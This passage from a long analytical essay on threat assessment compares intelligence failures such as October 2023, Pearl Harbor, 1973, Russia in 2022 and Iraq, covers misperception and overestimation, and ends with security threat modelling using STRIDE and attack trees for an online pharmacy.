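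1. The army's idea of the threat from Hamas did not match reality.
2. Intelligence officers understood the threat poorly and failed to give enough warning.
3. The army did not engage with the Jericho Wall plan.
4. Its organisational and operational culture was flawed.
5. There was a persistent gap between the threats it defined and the response it prepared.
6. Commanders made poor decisions and deployed forces badly on the night of the attack.

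The causes overlap too much to tell which mattered most. Jericho Wall, for instance, was neglected partly because Hamas was misunderstood. The fifth cause is the most distinctive because it could have led to disaster even with good intelligence. A senior officer told Ynet that the General Staff had classed Hamas as a "terror army" years earlier, but that the army kept planning for a much weaker terrorist organisation.

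The committee also said that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. This is compatible with the Shin Bet's complaint about its shortage of spies. Israel had enough information to see how Hamas would attack and that Hamas was practising, but a source close to the Hamas leadership might have told Israel when the attack would happen.

Turgeman's committee found that nobody had properly investigated how the army handled Jericho Wall. Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* reports that Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, therefore appointed a panel under another retired general, Roni Numa. In July 2026, Numa made his first public remarks on the review in Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." According to his panel's preliminary findings, the belief that Hamas was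 deterred persisted through the terms of three chiefs of staff.

By October 2026, ten months after its appointment, the panel had not published its conclusions. Oren Solomon, who led one of the army's inquiry teams, alleges in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* that the army was withholding them for political reasons before an election. This is one man's accusation, but almost everyone who has investigated the attack has a stake in the findings. Zamir led Southern Command when Israel found the earlier version of the plan, and The Jerusalem Post noted that he might therefore be a main target of the inquiry he was setting up. Turgeman's committee examined only the army, not its dealings with politicians or other agencies.

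A state commission of inquiry, with members selected by the judiciary, would be more independent. Netanyahu opposed one for three years, then offered to accept one under a unity government, according to The Times of Israel's *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry*. Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 in November 2026 to give preliminary approval to a bill that would create one. The bill's sponsor belongs to the party of Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff in 2018 and so has a stake too.

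Until such a commission reports, an agency's admissions of its own mistakes are more credible than its accusations against others. The army had little to gain by saying that it misunderstood Hamas for years. The Shin Bet's criticism of government policy may be right, but it also shifts blame away from the Shin Bet.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) did much to establish the idea that a warning can be available and still go unrecognised. The book is about Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Wohlstetter used "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around it.

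In 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each. In retrospect this looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but at the time Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan was indeed preparing. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai and Malay coast and Borneo as possible targets. In Hawaii, General Walter Short was most worried about sabotage, so he had the army's aircraft parked close together where sentries could guard them, which also made them easier to bomb.

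Wohlstetter's explanation fits Pearl Harbor better than it fits October 2023. Nobody in Washington had combined the clues into a firm warning about Hawaii, whereas in Israel V and the Unit 8200 analyst had linked the rehearsals to the plan and told their superiors, who rejected the connection. Hanauer and Connell draw the same contrast with the attacks of September 2001, before which American agencies had failed to "connect the dots".

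### The assumption about Egypt in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. These assumptions became known as "the concept".

The concept rested on good secret sources and had been roughly right. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a more limited war. He would send his army across the Suez Canal, under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and use the shock to restart diplomacy. This plan didn't require long-range bombers, but the Israelis kept looking for preparations for the larger war he had given up on.

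Events earlier that year had also seemed to confirm the concept. In spring 1973 Israel's chief of staff prepared for war while the head of military intelligence insisted that it was unlikely. No war came, which made the intelligence chief look like the better judge when he said the same thing in the autumn. Days before the attack, a junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that Egyptian exercises along the canal were a cover for a full assault. His superior at Southern Command did not send them on. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war, later drew attention to both reports.

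### Mirror imaging, deception and blocked warnings

These failures had different causes and need different remedies, though people often describe them all as failures of imagination. One cause is mirror imaging, or judging an opponent by oneself. In 1941 many American officials doubted that Japan would attack a country with several times its industrial output, because they thought an attack would be suicidal. Japan's leaders had lost most of their oil imports to an American embargo and thought that waiting would be worse. In 1973 Israeli officers focused on whether Egypt could win a war, but Sadat was considering whether fighting one could change his bargaining position. But the Israelis had taken their idea of Egypt's requirements for going to war from Egyptian sources, so part of their error was relying on old information.

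Mirror imaging may not fully explain the surprise of October 2023, although Israeli leaders did assume that Hamas wouldn't risk its rule over Gaza. Ynet reports that Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote the operational plan, opposed carrying it out, arguing that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring about the collapse of Hamas. Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the leaders who wanted to go ahead, disagreed with him, and he lost his post. At least one senior member of Hamas therefore weighed the costs much as the Israelis expected. The Israelis' mistake was to treat an argument inside Hamas as settled, and thinking more carefully about "what Hamas wants" might not have corrected it.

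Deception is a different problem because the enemy supplies some of the evidence. In 1941 Japan's carriers kept radio silence while stations at home sent false traffic to suggest the fleet was still in Japanese waters. Egypt held repeated exercises, so the real preparations looked like another drill. Hamas used protests along the border fence as cover for planting explosives. Each deception was easier because it fitted what the defender already believed. But deception explains little about Israel's response to V., because Hamas rehearsed in full view of the cameras and the plan Israel had obtained was genuine.

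In her case and Siman-Tov's, organisations failed to pass dissent upwards. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy in Israeli military intelligence, which they say stifled dissent, particularly from women. Jones and Pinfold think bias against women may have played a part but warn against putting too much weight on it, since officials also dismissed the plan itself. Zamir apparently accepts the criticism of the hierarchy. Fabian reports in *IDF chief says military learning from disaster* that in October 2026 Zamir gave V a certificate of appreciation and told his generals not to suppress critical thinking.

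Halevi might have acted if V's emails had reached him, but most of the senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall already agreed with the colonel who called her warning imaginary, and the red teams more or less agreed too. Passing a warning upwards helps only if someone at the top is open to believing it or willing to take precautions without believing it.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Anyone who reads V's email today knows that the attack happened, which makes it hard to judge how convincing the email should have been. Wohlstetter made the same point about Pearl Harbor, where investigators knew from the attack which clues had been signals. Before the Hamas attack, the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller about undercover agents, had rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas fighters stormed the Gaza fence. This is a small piece of evidence of how such an attack looked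 beforehand. But the producers had not seen the attack plan, so their reaction excuses the public's surprise more than the army's.

Inquiries also leave out warnings of attacks that never happened. An investigator who works backwards from an attack will nearly always find someone who predicted it, but has no reason to count the equally confident predictions that failed. Hanauer and Connell report, for example, that Israeli officials ignored warnings from foreign counterparts that Hamas was planning "something big". This is less damning than it sounds, because a warning so vague could precede almost anything and we don't know how many others like it Israel received.

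Whether commanders should have acted on a warning depends on how often such warnings are correct. Suppose that reinforcing the border after a warning costs $5 million and would avert a loss that the government values at $10 billion. The government should reinforce if more than one warning in 2,000 is correct. If one in 300 is correct, it should act on all of them, and it will be wrong 299 times for each attack it stops. If one in 5,000 is correct, it should ignore them, even though an inquiry after a disaster will find that somebody ignored a correct warning.

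It is also hard to tell whether a warning was wrong when no attack follows. Investigators learned during the war that Hamas had come close to carrying out Jericho Wall at least twice, around holidays in the spring of 2022 and 2023. An analyst who had warned of an invasion on one of those dates would have looked wrong, although Hamas had been preparing one. If a defender responds less after each false alarm, an enemy can also deliberately cause false alarms by repeatedly mobilising and then standing down.

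### Whether surprise is inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, so analysts can't interpret it without some prior belief, and any belief firm enough to be useful will sometimes mislead them. He added that the usual reforms create problems of their own. An agency that always assumes the worst will spend too much and raise so many alarms that people stop listening. One that appoints a devil's advocate may come to treat the objections as a formality. Betts thought reforms could bring modest improvements, but he still recommended "tolerance for disaster".

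The red teams of September 2023 seem to support his argument, although the army set them up only weeks before the attack. The events of spring 1973 also support it, because taking one warning seriously made the next easier to dismiss.

But a country that is almost certain to suffer some surprises can still reduce their number. Suppose it faces ten well-prepared attacks and has a 50 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 99.9 percent. If better methods cut the chance of missing each attack to 20 percent, the chance of at least one surprise is still 89 percent, so Betts would still be right. But the expected number of surprises falls from five to two.

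Successful warnings show that improvement is possible. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American naval codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, and their admiral believed them and laid an ambush. American agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which compares successful warnings with failures, concludes that leaders act when a warning is specific and they are already receptive to it. V's warning specified how Hamas would attack but not when, and her superiors were not receptive.

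Defenders can also limit the damage when warning fails. Hanauer and Connell think Israel could probably have prevented or significantly contained the conflict if officials had properly analysed, shared and acted on the information they already had. Containment is a safer claim than prevention, because Hamas might have postponed its attack if it had seen reinforcements, as it had apparently held back before. More troops on the border would have helped whenever the attack came, even if their commanders still thought an invasion unlikely.

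The Israeli army now says it will prepare for surprise attacks on several fronts "even when deterrence and warnings fail", and will plan around what enemies can do rather than what they intend. It will update its scenarios every six months. Planning around capabilities would protect it from misjudging an enemy's intentions again, but in 2023 it also badly misjudged capabilities, expecting several dozen attackers when thousands came. This kind of planning also takes more resources, because many groups and governments could do great harm but don't intend to. An army that prepares against all of them will have fewer troops for the one that means to attack, and its preparations may alarm neighbours who had no hostile plans.

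## Cases where opponents were judged too strong or too hostile

Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Ukrainian forces held the city, and the Russian troops outside it retreated after a few weeks. Overestimating Russia gave American officials a reason not to send Ukraine weapons.

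### Russia's army in 2022

Cohen and O'Brien (2024) argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that experts grossly overestimated Russia's forces, dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting, and were far too certain about both. They collected 181 reports, articles and press comments, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the discussion, and nearly all expected Russia to win a conventional war quickly, with one saying it could be "basically over in a day or so".

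Analysts overestimated Russia's advantage partly because they compared total active troops, 900,000 to Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one. Russia had gathered at most about 200,000 troops on the border, against a Ukrainian army of about 150,000. Analysts also neglected things that are harder to count. Cohen and O'Brien found that analysts wrote little about Russian supply lines and almost nothing about Russian corruption, although they treated Ukrainian corruption as a serious weakness. Analysts took Russia's scripted exercises as evidence of skill and gave Ukraine little credit for eight years of fighting in the Donbas, during which it had doubled its number of artillery battalions.

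The military historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the report's foreword, adds that British instructors in Ukraine had seen the improvement. Their reports went into a separate file, and nobody passed them to more senior officials. He also blames mirror imaging, as analysts expected Russia to begin with "shock and awe", an American term for what American forces did to Iraq in 2003.

Cohen and O'Brien think the structure of the profession explains why so few people objected. Most of the analysts had political science degrees and think-tank careers. They specialised in Russia rather than Ukraine, cited one another, and depended on a few leading figures for advancement. Much of their funding came from the US Department of Defense, which did not much want to hear that Russia was weak. The explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that the analysts agreed and were wrong. Some outsiders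 did better, including two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, which supports the explanation a little.

The most serious charge against forecasts of a quick Russian victory is that they discouraged military aid to Ukraine. In January 2022 two analysts argued in *Foreign Policy* that Western weapons would make no difference, because Russia would win before Ukrainians could learn to use them. Their conclusion follows if the forecast is right. Suppose a weapon takes a month to deliver and master. A minister who sees a 10 percent chance that Ukraine's army will still be fighting by then should value the shipment one-sixth as much as a minister who sees a 60 percent chance, even if both want Ukraine to win.

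It is harder to show that the forecasts changed what governments did. Peter Rutland, in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), notes that officials had other reasons to hold back advanced weapons, such as fear that Russia would capture them. Strachan thinks fear of nuclear escalation also restrained Washington. Pessimism probably delayed some aid, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of these other concerns.

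### What the specialists answer

In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, Renz (2023) blames politicians and pundits more than specialists for misjudging Russia's military. In January 2014 a NATO college held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?", which concluded that Russia mattered much less than before. After Russia seized Crimea weeks later, Western officials swung to the opposite view and began to describe Putin as a master strategist. Specialists warned against this, including the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll, who wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia was now the greater danger.

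Renz also says that none of the specialists whose forecasts she reviewed confidently predicted victory within days or weeks. Cohen and O'Brien quote the prominent American analyst Michael Kofman's view that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, while Renz quotes his warning that it would be hard to predict how a war would end after the first move. He seems to have been confident about the fighting and doubtful about what Russia would gain from it. But the decision about weapons depended on the fighting, which he misjudged.

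Dougherty (2022), in *Strange Debacle*, defends the analysts differently. They assumed that Russia would follow its own military doctrine, but it sent small units forward without artillery or infantry support and attacked on many fronts with no overall commander. A limited offensive in the Donbas might have gone much better. Cohen and O'Brien reply that supply problems and poor tactics would have hurt Russia under any plan. They also make the strong point that before the war analysts had counted an attack on many fronts among Russia's advantages.

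Outside the intelligence agencies, the invasion was less widely foreseen than Cohen and O'Brien suggest. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed English-language forecasts from late 2021 onwards and found that most called a full invasion unlikely, usually on the grounds that it would do Russia too much harm. The forecasters were right about the harm, but they underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks and how likely he was to misjudge them. Many experts therefore thought Russia was both stronger and less hostile than it was.

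In a poll of 362 international relations scholars in December 2021 and January 2022, 56 percent expected Russia to use force against Ukrainian troops or in new parts of Ukraine within a year. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* reproduces the poll. A minor incursion would have counted, and the poll had no question about a full invasion, so the result doesn't show how many scholars expected one.

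The most systematic check comes from Norway's defence research institute. In *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina*, Wicken and Beadle (2024) reviewed what ten of the experts most often cited in Norwegian media said about the war in Ukraine between June 2021 and June 2023. They found 173 predictions clear enough to check, and counted each as correct if the outcome the expert called most likely happened. Overall, 81 percent of the predictions were correct, but only 48 percent of those about whether Russia would launch a full invasion and how it would unfold were.

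The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "no change" would have scored 80 percent. Many of the predictions concerned unlikely events such as the use of nuclear weapons. Experts who got the invasion wrong did about as well on other questions as those who got it right, so being right about the invasion did little to predict who would be right later. The scoring treated "probably" and "almost certainly" the same, so the results don't show whether the experts were overconfident.

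None of this settles how strong Russia's army was in the long run. Rutland observes that Russia occupied as much as 27 percent of Ukraine and still held 18 percent in October 2024. But the forecasts that mattered in February 2022 were about the first few weeks, and later Russian gains don't make them correct.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the inspectors who then searched the country found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

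The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the case in a 2006 article, *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, and concluded that the agencies' central belief was wrong but reasonable. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. He had also hidden a nuclear programme that proved in 1991 to be more advanced than the agencies had thought. Afterwards he obstructed inspectors, even though this prolonged sanctions that cost Iraq a great deal of oil revenue. It was hard to see why he would do that if he had nothing to hide. American interrogators later learned that he did it partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

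Jervis found that analysts were far too certain and didn't notice how much of their certainty came from the story's general plausibility rather than from direct evidence. Once they believed Iraq had the weapons, they read each ambiguous item as a sign of them, then counted these readings as further confirmation. They also paid too little attention to what they had failed to find. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq was unarmed.

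He gave political pressure a smaller role than many critics do. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had some of these weapons. White House pressure can't explain their belief, though it may have made American analysts sound more certain.

Jervis's defence works better for October 2002 than for March 2003. Between those dates, United Nations inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles. Suppose an analyst began 90 percent sure that the weapons existed and thought inspectors had a 40 percent chance of missing them. After a fruitless search, she should be 78 percent sure. If she had put the chance of missing them at 20 percent, the figure falls to 64 percent. Those probabilities are still high, but they make a much weaker case for starting a war when the inspectors were asking for more time.

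### Why states see too much hostility

Jervis had described the general problem in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the 1968 article in which he compared Churchill and Chamberlain. To show how strongly expectations shape what people see, he cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People needed longer to recognise the altered cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first.

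Jervis doesn't think it is always irrational to fit new facts to an old belief. An astronomer who abandoned his theories after every odd measurement would make no progress. But Jervis thinks statesmen usually err by holding on to a view too long, as the astronomer Lalande did in 1795. Lalande noticed that what he took for a star had moved. He knew that stars don't do that, so he put a question mark beside the observation and missed the chance to discover Neptune.

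Some of his other hypotheses explain why that view is so often too pessimistic. He suggests that governments generally see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. A minister knows how confused her own government is, but she sees only what the other government says and does. If a foreign patrol crosses the border because its officer misread a map, she may take it for a test of her resolve. Governments also tend to assume that others can see their peaceful intentions, so when a neighbour arms, they blame the neighbour's ambitions and overlook their own build-up.

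Overestimates can reinforce each other. Suppose each of two countries wants 50 units of arms for other purposes, plus half of whatever it thinks the other has. If both count accurately, each settles at 100 units. If each overestimates the other by half, each settles at 200, although neither wants a war. If each thinks the other has twice what it has, they never settle, because every addition on one side leads to an equal addition on the other. The mathematician L. F. Richardson modelled arms races with similar equations, and later writers built on his work to describe the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear.

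### When the opponent is an aggressor

One side can try to end a spiral by making a concession or ceasing to arm, so that the other feels less threatened, but this can be disastrous if the other side wants to attack. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region that held most of Czechoslovakia's fortifications. The Czechs lost their best line of defence, and six months later German troops occupied Prague.

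Jervis criticises the spiral theorists for overlooking this. They assumed that the Soviet Union was arming mainly because it feared the West, but gave little evidence for this. Their opponents, who favoured deterrence, assumed that the Soviet Union was expansionist. He thinks the two camps disagreed about Soviet intentions, which no general theory could settle, rather than about values or how international politics works.

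The belief that an opponent is hostile is also hard to correct. When the Soviet government praised a Western proposal, people in the West became suspicious of the proposal. The spiral theorists called this reaction emotional, but Jervis points out that it makes sense for anyone who already thought the Soviets were aggressive. However, that person would be just as suspicious of a sincere peace offer as of a trick. Fortifications and air defences are safer precautions when an opponent's intentions are unclear, because they protect against an aggressor and frighten a nervous neighbour less than tanks do, though an aggressor can use them to shield an attack.

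### How governments read intentions

Anyone can promise peace, so in principle a government can learn more about an adversary's intentions from actions an aggressor would be unwilling to take just to seem peaceful, such as withdrawing an army or scrapping missiles. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo asked whether governments actually judge intentions this way. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews.

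She compared three explanations. The first two were that governments look mainly at costly actions, or mainly at changes in military strength. Her own, which fitted the cases best, was that leaders and intelligence services pay attention to different things. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and vivid information, especially their impressions of the people they meet. Intelligence services rely on weapons counts because they have spent years collecting those figures and know them well.

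Personal impressions misled Chamberlain, who came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 thinking he could trust him to keep his word. They were a good guide for Reagan, whose meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet policy was really changing. Yarhi-Milo didn't try to work out who judged intentions correctly, since that would require knowing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders privately intended. Her study shows which evidence people relied on, so it doesn't establish whether leaders or intelligence services are the better judges.

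Weapons counts are limited as evidence of intent because a frightened country and an aggressive one may both buy tanks. They can also be a poor guide to how well an army will fight, as the war in Ukraine showed.

### Road deaths after September 2001

The harm done by exaggerating a threat is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had been calmer. Researchers have tried in only a few cases, including American road deaths after the attacks of September 2001. Many Americans avoided flying and drove instead, which is much more dangerous over the same distance. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that terrorists would have had to cause a disaster on the scale of September 11 about once a month to make flying as risky as driving.

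The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that the switch from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks killed about 350 people in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. He later put the total at about 1,500 over twelve months. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated in 2009 that the total might be as high as 2,300.

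Jenny Su and colleagues disputed the explanation that same year. They found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the north-eastern states, nearest the attacks, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also risen. They suspected stress more than a fear of flying. In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded by comparing states, and found that deaths rose more where driving had increased more. Both causes may have contributed. The estimate of 1,500 extra deaths also depends on how many people would have died anyway. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, so the estimate is less than 4 percent of that year's deaths, and a small change in the assumed trend could raise or lower it by hundreds.

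I would put the figure between several hundred and about 2,000. Most of it came from public fear rather than official decisions, but official precautions can have the same effect. Blalock and colleagues also found that new baggage screening cut air passenger numbers by about 6 percent, and some of the people who stopped flying presumably drove instead.

### Incentives to exaggerate and to dismiss

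Officials have good reasons to overstate a threat rather than understate it. If an attack succeeds, everyone can see who failed to prevent it, but a government that prepares for an attack that never comes can say its preparations worked. Armed forces also need strong opponents to justify their budgets. Renz notes that evidence of Russian strength was useful to people who wanted Western governments to spend more on conventional forces after two decades of fighting insurgents.

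Dougherty argues that the caution is justified because overestimating an enemy wastes resources, while underestimating one "leads to catastrophe". That is a fair argument for a country planning its own defence, but it works less well for a country deciding whether to help another. Western governments that overrated Russia also underrated Ukraine, and Ukrainians suffered much of the resulting harm.

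Caution can also build up unnoticed. Dougherty says Pentagon analysts reportedly assumed that Russia's commanders were competent, its equipment worked and its plans were sound. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time. A minister might mistake the resulting forecast for the most likely outcome and add her own safety margin, which would count the caution twice.

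The incentives to dismiss a threat are strongest when a warning requires immediate action. Reinforcing a border overnight means waking people, cancelling leave and perhaps provoking the other side, and the officer who orders it will look foolish if nothing happens. A government may also have staked its reputation on good relations with the opponent. Ukraine's leaders played down the danger in early 2022, partly because they still hoped to avert an invasion.

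The same organisation can therefore exaggerate an enemy when it asks for next year's budget and dismiss a report that the enemy will attack this week. Past mistakes also affect later judgments. American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002, and Western officials similarly went from underestimating Russia to overestimating it after Crimea. Incentives can't fully explain these errors, though, because the officials in Friedman's survey tended towards false positives even though their answers had no consequences.

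## How security practitioners model an attacker

A company with a website has thousands of possible attackers and will never hear of most of them, whereas an army usually knows which enemy it is worried about. The company's security staff therefore spend less time on what any one opponent intends and more on what anybody could do with the system they protect.

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid with a code unique to its owner. People paint it on their valuables to prove they own them. Schneier's idea was to paint it on *someone else's* valuables and then call the police. He argues that engineers don't naturally think like this, because their job is to make things work.

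His other example is a toy ant farm whose maker mails live ants to whatever address the customer writes on a card, so anyone can have ants sent to a stranger. The computer scientist Ed Felten discusses this example in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Felten thinks security people are right to be bothered by it, even though unexpected ants do little damage, because a clever attacker can often combine several harmless failures into a serious one.

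Felten describes companies that sent automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by working out what mail might end up there, or by deciding that using an address they didn't control was a bad idea even if they couldn't see how it might hurt them. Felten prefers the second approach because it doesn't depend on the designer being cleverer than the attacker. This is good advice when the fix is as easy as changing an address, but a company can't fix every oddity in its systems.

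Designers mostly test whether a product works, because customers pay for that and the test is easy to define. For example, a tester can show that patients can order medicine by ordering some. To show that nobody else can order it in a patient's name, she would have to rule out every trick anyone might try, and no specification lists them all.

Designers who think about security may still protect the wrong thing. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe electricity meters that customers topped up with tokens bought from a shop. In one system, the designers protected the value recorded on the token but not the code for the price of electricity. People could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, so a meter would run almost for ever.

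Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023), in *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven organisations. Interviewees said that developers tend to think from the "happy flow", in which everything goes as planned, and that some find talk of attacks far-fetched, much like the Israeli colonel who called V's warning imaginary. One interviewee said that "worst-case thinking really needs to be taught to people". Schneier suspects that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, though he admires a University of Washington course in which students write security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car when she gave only her last name. Neither source measures whether such teaching works.

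### Four questions about a pharmacy

Practitioners don't rely only on people who naturally think this way. They also use threat modelling, a structured analysis of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
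2. What could go wrong with it?
3. How will we respond?
4. Did we do a good job?

Some of Shostack's colleagues ask in the last question whether they did a "good enough" job, which is easier for beginners to answer.

Consider an online pharmacy that fills prescriptions by post. To answer the first question, its developers usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, where it goes and where the system stores it. In words, the diagram might look like this:

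- A doctor sends a prescription to the pharmacy's order program.
- The order program saves the prescription in a database.
- The patient logs in to the order program, chooses the prescription and confirms a delivery address.
- The order program sends the order to a pharmacist, who checks it, packs the medicine and hands it to a courier.

The developers also mark trust boundaries, the places where information passes between parts of the system that they trust to different degrees. The patient's message crosses one when it arrives from the internet, because the order program can't verify from the message alone who typed it. They write down their assumptions too, for example that doctors keep their passwords secret.

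### Searching for what can go wrong

The developers could answer the second question by brainstorming attacks, but people who have never attacked anything may not think of many. In *The threats to our products*, Microsoft employees Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed six categories to guide the search, which they called STRIDE after their initials. They used "threat" for any event that could harm a system, "malicious or otherwise", a broader meaning than an adversary's capability and intent.

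| Category | What the attacker does | Example at the pharmacy | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Logs in with a patient's stolen password | Text a code to the patient's phone |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg | Have doctors sign prescriptions digitally |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Orders medicine, then says that someone else did | Keep a record that users can't alter |
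| Information disclosure | Reads private data | Finds out who takes antidepressants | Encrypt records and limit who can open them |
| Denial of service | Makes the service unavailable | Floods the website so that patients can't order insulin | Filter the traffic and take orders by phone |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers he shouldn't have | Uses a patient's account to approve his own order | Check what each user may do at every step |

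The developers then go through the diagram piece by piece. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, lists which categories apply to which parts. An attacker can impersonate people outside the system, and those people can deny what they did, so spoofing and repudiation apply to them. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to stored data and data in transit. All six categories apply to a running program.

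The pharmacy has three kinds of user (patients, doctors and pharmacists), one program, one database and four links between them. That makes 6 + 6 + 3 + 12 = 27 combinations to check, even for a system this small. For each one, the developers go through a checklist of known problems and cross out those that their assumptions rule out, so they may dismiss a real danger if an assumption is wrong.

Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, presents this procedure as usable by people who aren't security experts. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that it does not sort attacks neatly. For example, someone who gains a pharmacist's powers can also change doses and read records, so the same attack belongs in three rows. This overlap matters little if the aim is to notice the attack. The Dutch organisations used STRIDE loosely, as a prompt for discussion, and few of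 their teams could use it without a security expert present. Scandariato and colleagues tested with students how many real problems the procedure finds.

Shostack lists four responses to the third question: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. For example, the pharmacy might store photographs of patients' identity cards that it looks at once and never uses again. Protecting the photographs better would reduce the risk of theft, and no longer collecting them would eliminate it. The pharmacy could also insure itself against the cost of a data breach, but its patients' secrets would still be exposed.

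The fourth question often gets the least attention. Sion and colleagues found no strict process for following up the results, and said that when hired experts later tried to break in, they tended to find problems that teams had never fixed. Many interviewees valued the discussion more than the document it produced. Developers may learn more from the discussion, but attackers can still exploit any weakness the team discusses and doesn't fix.

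### The attacker's cheapest route

STRIDE produces a list of possible attacks without ranking them. One way to compare them is an attack tree, which Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, describes as a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker needs only one of them. Others are steps that he must complete together. If each step has a cost, two rules give the cost of the goal:

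Cost of alternatives = the cost of the cheapest one

Cost of steps that are all necessary = the sum of their costs

Suppose an attacker wants one packet of a strong painkiller he hasn't been prescribed. The table lists five ways he could get it, with invented costs for each. The last two columns show how his costs change if the courier stops leaving parcels on doorsteps, and if the pharmacy also texts the patient a code before accepting a new delivery address.

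| Route | Steps and costs | At first | No parcels on doorsteps | Text codes as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a patient's parcel | Learn when it is due (£20) and take it (£40) | £60 | £400 | £400 |
| Take over a patient's account | Get the password (£50) and arrange another address (£150) | £200 | £200 | £700 |
| Pose as a doctor | Get the password (£500) and the doctor's security key (£2,000) | £2,500 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
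| Bribe a pharmacist | Pay the bribe (£5,000) | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Forge a digital signature | Break the encryption (£10 million) | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| **Cheapest route** | | **£60** | **£200** | **£400** |

At first, the easiest attack hardly involves the computer system. The thief might ring the helpline, give a patient's name and hear when the parcel will arrive. The helpline's openness and the courier's habit of leaving parcels on doorsteps each looked harmless, but together they let the thief steal the parcel, which is the kind of combination Felten describes.

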